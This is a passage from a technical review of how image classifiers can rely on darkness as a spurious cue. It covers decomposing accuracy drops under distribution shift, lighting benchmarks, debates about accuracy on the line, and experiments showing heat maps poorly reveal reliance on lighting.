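None of the three numbers alone separates confounding from degradation. With two classes, a useful fourth number is the effect of darkness on one class minus its effect on the other. For the classifier that follows darkness, going from bright to dark raises accuracy on jack-o'-lanterns by 100 percentage points and lowers accuracy on traffic lights by 100, a difference of 200. For the third classifier in the table, darkness lowers accuracy on both classes by 25 points, so the difference is zero.

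Measuring a group's accuracy precisely takes enough pictures. If the true accuracy on a group is 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/*n*) for *n* pictures, which is 2.8 percentage points for 200 pictures and 5.7 for 50. Worst-group accuracy is especially sensitive to noise because it is the lowest of many estimates. If a benchmark had 800 groups of 200 test pictures each, and a classifier's true accuracy was 88% on every group, the lowest measured accuracy would still typically be around 80%.

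*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) chose among corrected networks by their average validation accuracy over groups, and found this unreliable on a dataset called Follicles. Even with true labels for the confound, networks with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test data, and some did worse than the uncorrected network, although the network with the best validation score also did best on the test data. When an automatic method supplied the group labels instead, choosing by validation score worked about as well as choosing at random. The method may have picked up a property other than the confound, because its groups seemed to differ mainly in follicle size.

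The ordinary average is still worth reporting, because training a model to resist misleading cues can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, on examples where a misleading cue had caused errors. As the share of such examples in the fine-tuning data rose, both models (Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) became more accurate on other kinds of misleading cue and less accurate on ordinary pictures. That experiment was not about lighting, but the worked example contains the same trade-off. The classifier that follows shape scores five points lower on the matched test than the one that follows darkness.

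### Splitting a drop into its parts

Often the harm has to be measured without a designed test, after a classifier in use has lost accuracy. The drop may have occurred because the new data contains more dark pictures, or because darkness now goes with different classes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a formula for splitting the drop between these two causes.

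Let *P* be the training data, *Q* the new data and *Z* some property of each example, here whether the picture is dark. Let *R_P*(*z*) be the average loss on training-type data with *Z* = *z*, and *R_Q*(*z*) the same for the new data. (Counting each error as a loss of 1 makes these error rates.) The method also needs a shared distribution *S*, which gives most weight to values of *Z* that are common in both datasets. Cai and colleagues make the weight of each value proportional to *p*(*z*)*q*(*z*)/(*p*(*z*) + *q*(*z*)), where *p* and *q* are its frequencies in the two datasets. The increase in loss from *P* to *Q* is then the sum of three terms:

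1. E_*S*[*R_P*(*Z*)] − E_*P*[*R_P*(*Z*)], the effect of moving from the training mix of *Z* to the shared mix;
2. E_*S*[*R_Q*(*Z*) − *R_P*(*Z*)], the effect of a change in the losses at the same values of *Z*;
3. E_*Q*[*R_Q*(*Z*)] − E_*S*[*R_Q*(*Z*)], the effect of moving from the shared mix to the new one.

One example is the classifier from the first section that recognizes shapes well by day and poorly at night. It misclassifies 5% of the bright pictures in each class, all dark traffic lights and no dark jack-o'-lanterns. Half of its training pictures are dark, and 10% of those are traffic lights. Suppose that 80% of the new pictures are dark, and half of those are traffic lights.

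| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures that are dark | 50% | 80% |
| Error rate, bright pictures | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate, dark pictures | 10% | 50% |
| Error rate, all pictures | 7.5% | 41% |

The error rate rises by 33.5 percentage points. In the shared distribution, 68% of pictures are dark, and the three terms are 0.9, 27.3 and 5.3 points. The increase in the share of dark pictures accounts for the first and third terms, or about 6 points, and the middle term accounts for the rest. The exact division is partly a convention. If the share of dark pictures had risen to 80% and nothing else had changed, the error rate would have risen by only 1.5 points. The third term is larger because it uses the new data's higher error rate for dark pictures.

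The middle term is large here because dark pictures are now more often traffic lights. But it would also be large if the class mix were unchanged and a worse camera made the dark pictures harder to read. *Z* can be any function of the picture and its label, so a second calculation can distinguish these causes by using the combination of lighting and class as *Z*, whose values are then the four groups. In the example, each group has the same error rate in both datasets, so the new middle term is zero and the whole increase comes from the mix of groups. A worse camera would have raised the error rates within the groups.

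Using the whole picture as *Z* would be a mistake for this purpose. A photograph of a traffic light at night has the same correct label in both datasets, so the changed link between darkness and class would appear in the first and third terms, as a change in the mix of pictures.

When *Z* has few values, the calculation requires only counting. When *Z* is as complicated as a network's embeddings, Cai and colleagues train an extra classifier to tell the training data from the new data, and give more weight to examples that it cannot confidently assign to either. The method requires some overlap between the two datasets, because if the training data contains no dark traffic lights, there is nothing to compare the new ones with.

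The terms also suggest different remedies. Cai and colleagues trained two models to predict employment from census records, one using only people aged 25 or under and the other using data in which that age group was over-represented. For the model trained only on young people, most of the drop on the general population was in the third term, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. For the other model, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. By analogy, someone whose training data has few dark pictures may only need to give them more weight, but someone who has none must collect some.

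They tested a popular remedy, DANN, on networks that classify land use from satellite images. The networks were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. DANN trains a network so that its embeddings do not reveal which of the two datasets an image came from. This reduced the part of the accuracy drop that came from differences in the embeddings, but increased the part that came from a changed relationship between embedding and label, and DANN was no more accurate on the new images than ordinary training. Training a network to give dark and bright pictures similar embeddings could fail in the same way.

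Part of any drop in accuracy may also be unavoidable. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) makes this point with simulated data, where the best possible predictor for the new data is known. No classifier with the same information can be more accurate than that predictor. In the example above, the classifier is 95% accurate on bright pictures and, if both classes are equally common, 50% accurate on dark ones. The limit for those dark pictures is 60%, because the shape cue is right 60% of the time. Degradation therefore accounts for 35 of the 45 lost percentage points and the confound for 10. With real photographs the limit is unknown, but the accuracy of a network trained on plenty of balanced dark pictures gives a rough lower bound.

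The share of dark pictures can rise because people are using the system more at night or because a camera is underexposing. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate changes in the population from faults in the data when the correct labels are missing or arrive late. The method reproduces each kind of change on older data with known labels to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. The case study was about predicting which customers will leave a company, so whether the approach works for cameras is an open question.

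### What the benchmarks vary

Lighting benchmarks fall into roughly three kinds. Some change the light or exposure and keep the subject the same, some include every class under every condition, and some use whatever mixture of classes and conditions occurs in the images.

| Benchmark | What varies | Does every class appear in every lighting condition? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, brightness | Digital brightening of ImageNet pictures | Yes, but no picture gets darker |
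| ImageNet-ES | Lamps and camera settings | Yes |
| ExDark | Kinds of low light | No, because it has no bright pictures |
| NICO++ | Contexts, including dim light | Yes, with different photographs in each |
| iWildCam | Site, time of day, species and camera | No, because species differ between day and night |
| ImageNet-X | Whatever differs between ImageNet pictures, with labels for "darker" and "brighter" | Not by design |

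ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES offer the cleanest comparison because every picture appears in every condition, so the mix of classes cannot change. ImageNet-C is little use for studying darkness because its brightness setting only makes pictures lighter. For ImageNet-ES, researchers photographed ImageNet pictures on a screen, with the lamps on or off and with different camera settings. Because a screen produces its own light, switching off the lamps doesn't reproduce nightfall. Both benchmarks could reveal a confound if researchers reported the results by class and looked at which wrong answers became more common, since an average over all classes hides these changes.

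ExDark is a collection of real photographs taken in low light. Measuring the harm from darkness requires comparing them with bright photographs from another collection, which will also differ in other ways.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, came closest to the crossed design with natural photographs. They chose 80 classes and ten contexts that make sense for all of them, covering nature, seasons, human surroundings and illumination. They searched the web for each combination, with phrases such as "dog sitting on grass", and kept a picture only if two annotators agreed on it, which left 232,400 of more than a million. Most of the 800 combinations have at least 200 pictures, but some have fewer, so class and context are still not entirely independent.

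The annotators presumably rejected photographs that were too dark for them to recognize the subject. NICO++ is therefore likely to understate degradation, but this selection makes it better suited to finding confounds.

Researchers usually test on NICO++ by leaving whole contexts out of training. This measures how well a classifier handles an unfamiliar context but reveals little about confounding, because a network trained without dim pictures can't have learned from that training to associate dimness with a particular class. To test for the confound, researchers would have to train on dim pictures of some classes but not others, then test on the missing combinations, which the labels in NICO++ make possible.

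The natural mixtures are closer to the conditions in which classifiers are used. Zhang and colleagues point out that the shifts in iWildCam are realistic, but researchers can't control their strength. The difference between a classifier's day and night scores on iWildCam combines the effects of visibility, the mix of species and any link the classifier has learned between darkness and species.

### Scores in dim light

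*Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports scores by context for CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest phrase. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues also tested their own method, SRE, which trains an addition to CLIP to attend to the same regions of a picture when its colours and brightness change. They used six of the NICO++ contexts and, for each test context, trained SRE only on the four that were not similar to it.

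| Context | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP with SRE |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Rock | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Autumn | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Dim light | 87.9% | 90.4% |
| Outdoor | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Water | 82.5% | 86.4% |

CLIP scored slightly higher in dim light than its 87.5% average across the other five contexts, and more than five points higher than it did for water, so dim light was not its hardest context. Three other ways of adapting CLIP scored between 89.0% and 90.6% on dim pictures.

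These scores are reassuring about degradation, at least for pictures in which people can still recognise the object. They don't rule out a confound, because each is an average over all the classes. CLIP might do very well on objects that people often photograph in dim light and badly on the rest, and the average could still be 87.9%.

It is also unclear how much dim pictures differ from CLIP's training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2025) warns that training data collected from the whole web is so varied that it may include the conditions a benchmark is supposed to hold back. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito et al., 2025) raises the related question of whether newer adaptation methods are improving or merely benefit from better pretrained networks.

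CLIP does much worse on camera-trap pictures. On Terra Incognita, a benchmark made from the pictures that Beery and colleagues used, a mid-sized version of CLIP averaged 33.9% accuracy, from 19.9% at one site to 52.1% at another. A larger version averaged 43.7%. Night and infrared pictures probably contribute to the low accuracy, but so do distance, vegetation and unfamiliar species.

Wang and colleagues also altered the test pictures. One alteration spreads each picture's brightness values evenly over the available range, which brightens most of an underexposed picture. It raised zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on Terra Incognita only slightly, from 33.9% to 34.5%, and lowered it by 0.3 and 1.9 points on two benchmarks of everyday objects. An uneven spread of brightness values therefore does not explain why CLIP does so poorly on camera-trap pictures, although the adjustment cannot restore detail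 or colour that the camera never recorded.

CLIP dates from 2021, and much stronger vision-language models now exist, so these scores are not a guide to how well the best models of 2026 perform in poor light.

An older experiment shows how a low starting accuracy can hide the effect of lighting. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered computer models of 30 objects, including a traffic light, in random positions and under bright, medium and dark lighting. They tested Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network of the time, and recorded the largest difference in accuracy between any two lighting settings for each object. The median of these differences was only 2.29 percentage points, but the median accuracy was 3.09%, so darkness could not have lowered it much. The network was 83% accurate on the same objects in ordinary positions, so varying the light in those positions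 would have been more informative.

Lighting had some effect on which wrong answers the network gave. Alcorn and colleagues listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object under each of the three lighting settings. For the median object, 47% of all the labels on these lists appeared on all three. The researchers concluded that certain positions lead to certain labels regardless of the light. That is fair, but more than half of the labels were missing from at least one list. Every picture had the same plain grey-brown background, so the experiment could not have produced an error caused by a dark scene behind the object.

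### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy under shift?

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found that classifiers that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data, which may make special tests for confounds seem unnecessary. The correlation was strong across many models and several datasets, including iWildCam. The title refers to a plot with one point for each model, with accuracy on familiar data on one axis and accuracy on shifted data on the other. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points lie close to a rising line.

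In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used seven datasets to compare ordinary training with methods designed to cope with shifts. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, none of the special methods clearly beat it. A natural conclusion was that misleading cues do little harm in practice, since a model that relied on them should have done well on familiar data and badly elsewhere.

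The line shows only how the models rank. It can lie far below equal accuracy, so every model may lose 20 points in the dark without weakening the correlation. If all the models rely on darkness to the same extent and differ mainly in how well they recognise objects, the better ones will score higher on both tests.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of the benchmarks are unsuitable for the question. They call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the shifted data, because the shift has not made the misleading correlations harmful. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on such cues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they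 examined still showed accuracy on the line.

In the worked example, suppose that a fraction *r* of jack-o'-lanterns in the new data are dark and the same fraction of traffic lights are bright. The classifier that follows darkness then has an accuracy of *r*, while the one that follows shape stays at 85%. On familiar data, *r* is 90%, so the darkness classifier is ahead. It stays ahead as long as *r* is above 85%, so under a mild shift it looks more robust than the shape classifier. If *r* falls to 50%, it is 35 points behind.

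Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well at any hospital whose X-rays were also taken after treatment, but it will fail on patients without a tube, who still need a diagnosis.

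Salaudeen and colleagues convincingly criticize what people inferred from the benchmarks. If a benchmark never makes darkness misleading, good scores on it are no evidence that a classifier ignores darkness. But their argument does not establish how often darkness becomes misleading in use. If a classifier will only encounter mild shifts, accuracy on familiar data may be a good way to choose it. Stanford HAI's article recommends selecting only benchmarks where accuracy on familiar data does not predict accuracy under the shift. This is sensible for testing whether a classifier uses a confound, but it would exaggerate how common the resulting errors are.

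In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for reversals inside the existing benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which of the shifted pictures each one classified correctly. They then used an algorithm to search for the subset of those pictures, of a given size, with the lowest correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy.

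Salaudeen and colleagues trained models on three camera-trap sites from Terra Incognita and tested them on 6,122 pictures from a fourth. Across all the test pictures, the correlation between the models' accuracy at the training sites and at the new site was 0.89. Their algorithm found a subset of about 1,000 pictures (16%) on which the correlation was −0.77, so models that did better at the training sites tended to do worse on those pictures. The paper's examples suggest that lighting is involved, because the subset includes bobcats photographed in infrared or partly hidden from view, but not bobcats in the centre of a daylight picture. The paper names daylight as a cue whose effect can't be seen in the overall correlation.

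For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 X-rays, about 77% of the total. For PACS, which tests whether models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons can recognise sketches, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below made up only 6% of the total.

An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the pictures using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets had strong positive correlations. The pictures that models most often got wrong had weak ones, so the selected pictures are not just the hardest. These checks make it likely that the better models share a real weakness on the selected pictures.

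They don't show that the weakness is reliance on daylight. Infrared pictures are also lower in quality, and the bobcats in the subset may be further away or less fully in view. The paper's only evidence on lighting is example pictures. It doesn't count the day and night pictures inside and outside the subset. iWildCam and similar collections record when each picture was taken, so researchers could count them, then check whether the better models make errors on night pictures of all species or mainly on those of species that appeared by day in the training pictures.

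## Do heat maps reveal that a classifier relies on lighting?

To measure a classifier's accuracy on traffic lights at night, someone must first suspect that lighting matters and sort the test pictures by it. Heat maps seem to avoid this step. A heat map gives each input value of a picture a score meant to show how much it mattered to the prediction. Software draws the scores as colours over the picture, and a person checks whether the classifier relied on the object or on something else.

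Heat maps are poor at revealing reliance on lighting because they highlight parts of a picture, while darkness can be a property of the whole picture. In a direct test published in 2026, the importance that lightness received in most heat maps depended mainly on the test picture's brightness, and hardly at all on whether the network had learned to use lightness as evidence.

### How a heat map is computed

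Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, has a fairly simple definition. The method compares the picture with a baseline, usually an entirely black picture, and divides the difference between the network's two scores among the input values. Let *F* be the network's score for a class, *x* the picture and *b* the baseline. Then:

importance of input *i* = (*x_i* − *b_i*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x_i* d*t*

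In practice, the software fades from the baseline to the picture in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as input *i* increases. It averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the picture and the baseline at input *i*. The results for all inputs add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*).

Suppose a classifier uses only brightness. Its score for "jack-o'-lantern" is 10 × (0.5 − *m*), where *m* is the picture's average brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Its input is a picture of a traffic light at night, divided into 196 equal squares. The lit lamp fills one square, with a brightness of 0.95, and the other 195 have a brightness of 0.05. The average is 0.055, so the score is 4.45 and the classifier wrongly labels the picture "jack-o'-lantern".

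With a black baseline, each dark square gets an importance of −0.0026 and the lamp gets −0.0485. The lamp is therefore 19 times as prominent on the map as any other square, although the classifier gave its answer because everything else was dark. With a white baseline, each dark square gets 0.0485 and the lamp gets 0.0026. This map highlights the night around the lamp, but a network that had relied on the street or the buildings could produce a similar one. Both maps are correct by the definition, but neither can show the classifier's cue, because the cue is the average of all the squares and has no single location.

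The same difficulty affects tests of heat maps. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, planted cues in pictures and measured what share of the importance assigned by each heat map fell within the altered region. They had to use cues that changed only part of the picture, because even a random map would score 100% if the cue covered all of it.

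### The lightness experiment

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of location by making lightness a separate input. They took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and converted them from red, green and blue to hue, lightness and saturation. A heat map then scores each of these three inputs separately at every pixel, so the researchers could calculate how much of the total importance went to lightness across the whole picture.

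They adjusted each picture's lightness values to one of three distributions, with averages of 0.33 (darkened), 0.5 (normalised) and 0.67 (brightened). For the confounded dataset, they darkened half the animals, brightened half the vehicles and normalised the rest, so every darkened picture showed an animal and every brightened one showed a vehicle. For the balanced dataset, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. For the third dataset, they normalised every picture. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each dataset and tested them on all three.

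The table gives the average AUROC in percent. AUROC is another name for the AUC used for skin lesions above, and 50 is chance.

| Training data | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested on normalised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Balanced | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| Normalised | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded data clearly used lightness. They scored higher than the others when lightness matched the class and much lower when it did not. Degradation cannot explain their score of 64.3, because the networks trained on balanced data scored 89.1 on the same pictures. The confounded networks had also learned a good deal about the objects, since they scored 87.0 on normalised pictures, where lightness was no help. A useful heat map should therefore look different for these networks than for the other two groups.

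Clark and colleagues tried five methods, including integrated gradients. Another, Gradient SHAP, similarly averages gradients, but at randomly chosen points. Two were versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs that contributed. The fifth, Deconvolution, also works backwards but keeps only positive signals. For each map, they divided the total importance of the lightness channel by the average for the three channels, ignoring signs.

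Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of the network's training data. The same pattern appears in the pictures' raw values, without any network. The traffic-light example suggests that this happens because integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the distance from the baseline, which is small in dark areas when the baseline is black. Lightness can therefore get a low score even in pictures that a network misclassifies because they are dark.

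Deconvolution was a partial exception. For networks trained on balanced or normalised data, its scores for lightness did not vary with the picture's lightness. For the confounded networks, they were slightly higher in both darkened and brightened pictures than in normalised ones, which is what a detector of this confound should produce. Deconvolution may have behaved differently because it does not multiply by the input values. Clark and colleagues also found that the gap between dark and bright pictures was somewhat wider for the confounded networks, especially with one version of LRP. The confound left some trace in the maps, but a person with only one network and nothing to compare it with would be unlikely to notice it.

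Detecting a reliance on lighting is harder in ordinary use than in this experiment. Most classifiers take red, green and blue values as input, so their heat maps have no lightness channel. The researchers created a lightness channel because they already had lightness in mind.

Even a perfect heat map might not show whether lighting is a confound. A network may need to measure how dark a picture is to recognize the shapes in it correctly. Clark and colleagues call such an input a suppressor. It carries no information about the class, but the network uses it to remove unwanted variation from inputs that do. A perfect heat map would give lightness a high score in a network that used it this way, even though lightness would not be a confound.

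### The watermark experiment

Heat maps should be better at revealing reliance on a watermark than on lighting, because a watermark has a definite place in the picture. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of them. In the confounded dataset, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced dataset, it appeared on half of each, and a third dataset had no watermarks. Networks trained on the confounded data again relied on the cue, as their AUROC fell from 92.3 on pictures with the same association to 79.0 on balanced ones.

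The researchers then made two versions of every test picture, with and without the watermark, and compared the importance of an average pixel in the watermark's area with that of an average pixel in the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means that the area got no special importance. These are the average ratios for cat pictures with integrated gradients, alongside those for a simple edge-detection filter that uses no network at all:

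| Source of the map | Test picture with watermark | Same picture without it |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with watermarks mostly on dogs | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Network trained with watermarks equally on both | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Network trained without watermarks | 2.44 | 1.17 |
| Edge-detection filter | 1.79 | 1.07 |

For the confounded and balanced networks together, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% or 3%. Importance was consistently a little higher when the watermark had been informative, but the difference is far too small to recognise in a single map.

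Clark and colleagues conclude that heat maps mainly reflect salience, or how much a structure stands out in the test picture. In another test that supports this, they reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest, and trained new networks. The new networks were about as accurate as the old ones, and the pictures contained the same information. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now assigned less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks, whereas Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still assigned more importance to the watermark. An arbitrary choice about how to store brightness can therefore change whether a heat map shows a cue as important.

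The conclusion goes slightly too far for the networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 on clean pictures to 87.1 on the balanced set, so the unfamiliar mark did interfere with their classification, and some of the importance it received may have been justified. Still, a bright patch on the map can mean that the network uses the watermark as evidence, that the watermark interferes with classification, or only that the watermark has sharp edges.

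### Looking for an unknown cue

Heat maps also performed unevenly in earlier experiments, where the conditions were more favourable. Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled photographs of birds, then altered part of every picture in one class by changing its brightness, blurring it, shifting its hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network could only become accurate by using the alteration, so for networks with over 95% accuracy, nearly all the importance should have fallen within the altered region. SHAP, the best of five methods, placed 69% there when the region covered 40% of the picture on average. The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence, although a network can use either as evidence, just as it can use either darkness or daylight.

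Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the person reading the map does not know which cue to look for. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to pictures that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if over 85% of those pictures moved into the cue's class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue and class.

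They compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which unrelated pictures score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For hand X-rays with the tag, maps from networks that relied on it scored 0.65 to 0.81 when compared with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, while maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. For dogs, with the simplest method (plain gradients), the normal networks scored higher than those that relied on the tag (0.76 versus 0.71). A person looking at such maps could easily suspect a normal network of relying on the tag.

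Of the three cues, the blurred background is the most like darkness, because it has no outline of its own. None of the heat-map methods reliably showed that a network relied on it, even when the researchers knew it was there.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps of such pictures do not reveal the problem. On hand X-rays, the similarity between maps from normal networks and maps from networks that relied on the tag was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. The lower values mean that the maps did differ, but the difference can't show a tag that isn't in the picture, and users usually have no normal network for comparison. Likewise, a heat map of a traffic light by day can't show what the classifier would do at night.

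They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible misleading cues and told the other nothing. These were the median ratings of classifiers that relied on a planted cue:

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
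|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Heat maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier, even after a warning. Only those who saw concept scores and knew what to look for rejected it. Overall, such explanations can confirm that a network relies on a cue if the cue is visible and someone already suspects it.

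*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this result, arguing that some of these explanations may be effective for unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation. Even if the maps contain the information, people must be able to read it from them, and in the user study they mostly could not.

### Removing parts of the picture

Another way to find out what a network relies on is to remove part of a picture and see how the prediction changes. Convolutional networks need pixel values in the gap, and filling it with black would add darkness. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and can run with some tokens left out.

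Kang and colleagues used a transformer with 196 tokens per picture. They removed one token at a time and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. Then they divided the largest fall for a token outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall for one inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the most influential token was in the surroundings.

On ImageNet, this revealed pictures where a watermark mattered more than the object. It also showed that training affects the ratio. On pictures that three networks of the same design all classified correctly, one network had an average ratio of 0.35, and the others had 0.64 and 0.68. One of the networks had an average ratio of 4.03 for traffic lights in pictures that at least one network had got wrong. This high ratio may have nothing to do with night, because very small objects often produce high ratios. Kang and colleagues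 also say that they have not checked the ratio against known spurious correlations.

The method is badly suited to detecting reliance on darkness, because removing one token leaves 195 that are just as dark. In the traffic-light example above, removing a dark square changes the classifier's score by about 0.0002 out of 4.45, while removing the lamp changes it by 0.046. On a heat map, the brightness classifier would seem to ignore everything except the lamp.

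Removing all the tokens outside the bounding box would have a larger effect, but it would remove the street, cars and buildings along with the night sky, and the tokens on the object would still be dark. If the prediction changed, we would know that the network relied on the surroundings, but not which property of them it used. Because lighting affects the whole image, isolating its effect requires keeping every region and changing only the lighting.

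### What heat maps have found

Heat maps have nonetheless led researchers to real confounds. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier that is not a neural network. In pictures of horses, the map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was worth checking because it was more common in that class. Clark and colleagues question whether such a map shows that a classifier uses the watermark, because watermarks stood out in their own experiments whether or not they were informative. However, they tested only neural networks, so their results may not apply to this classifier.

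Some conditions of the whole scene also appear in a particular part of the image, so a heat map can highlight them and a person can identify them. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2016 demonstration by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, in which heat maps showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow in the background. The dark corners in skin-lesion photographs are another example.

Looking at many maps together can also help. Lapuschkin and colleagues, and later Christopher Anders and colleagues, used software to cluster the maps of many pictures, so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each cluster. Yan and colleagues grouped pictures in a similar way to look for confounds in skin-cancer diagnosis. A mark that recurs in the same place should stand out even if the individual maps are noisy. Reliance on general darkness is harder to detect, because if maps largely follow the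 brightness of the picture, dark pictures would probably form their own cluster whether or not the network uses darkness as evidence. Seeing that cluster might still prompt someone to run a balanced test.

The 2026 experiments by Clark and colleagues were also limited to five methods at their default settings, small convolutional networks, and artificial watermarks and changes in lightness. They calculated how much of the variation each factor explained for the watermark, but for lightness they provided only histograms. Other methods or better settings might separate the networks better, though Clark and colleagues reply that tuning a method usually requires knowing in advance which parts of the picture matter.

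If someone already suspects a condition, Zhou and colleagues' advice offers a way around this. They recommend testing heat maps on networks that are certain to use a known cue before interpreting the real network's maps. For darkness, this would mean training one network on data where darkness predicts the class and another on data where it doesn't, then checking whether people can tell their heat maps apart.

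## How can concepts inside the network explain an error made in the dark?

Darkness often isn't confined to a region that a heat map could highlight, but a network can still represent it. A concept is a direction or single unit in the embedding that people can match to a describable property. Because the embedding represents the whole image, that property can also describe the whole image, as darkness does. A concept-based explanation shows which of these properties raised the wrong class's score, or what change would have led the network to the right class.

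In tests with planted confounds, the best of these methods identified the right cue for most errors. But someone must either think of the cue beforehand or recognise it afterwards in example pictures. The explanations also don't distinguish between darkness that misled the network and darkness that hid the object.

### The traffic light at night

The network that mistook a traffic light for a jack-o'-lantern was a ResNet-50, whose embedding has 2,048 units. Its final layer has a weight for every combination of unit and class. To compute a class's score, it multiplies each unit's activation (the unit's value for the picture) by the weight, then adds up the products and a constant. This makes it easy to calculate how much any unit contributed. Leemann and colleagues list three units for each of the two classes:

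| Class | Start of the unit's automatic description | Weight | Activation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack-o'-lantern | candles, burning, flame | 0.24 | 1.92 | 0.46 |
| Jack-o'-lantern | batting helmet, patella, spinal column | 0.14 | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| Jack-o'-lantern | birds, flamingo, new world blackbird | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Traffic light | stoplight, traffic light, traffic | 0.28 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
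| Traffic light | candles, burning, flame | 0.15 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| Traffic light | towers, buildings, condos | 0.19 | 1.18 | 0.22 |

The paper gives the weights and activations but not their products, which add up to 0.86 for "jack-o'-lantern" and 0.80 for "traffic light". Without the "candles" unit, which responds to dark pictures, the sums are 0.40 and 0.52 (before rounding), so the correct class, "traffic light", is ahead.

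The "candles" unit raises the scores of both classes, but it raises the "jack-o'-lantern" score by (0.24 − 0.15) × 1.92 = 0.17 more because its weight for that class is larger. A difference between two class scores is a difference in log-odds, so the unit makes "jack-o'-lantern" about 1.2 times as likely relative to "traffic light". This effect is modest compared with that of darkness in the worked example, which made "jack-o'-lantern" nine times as likely.

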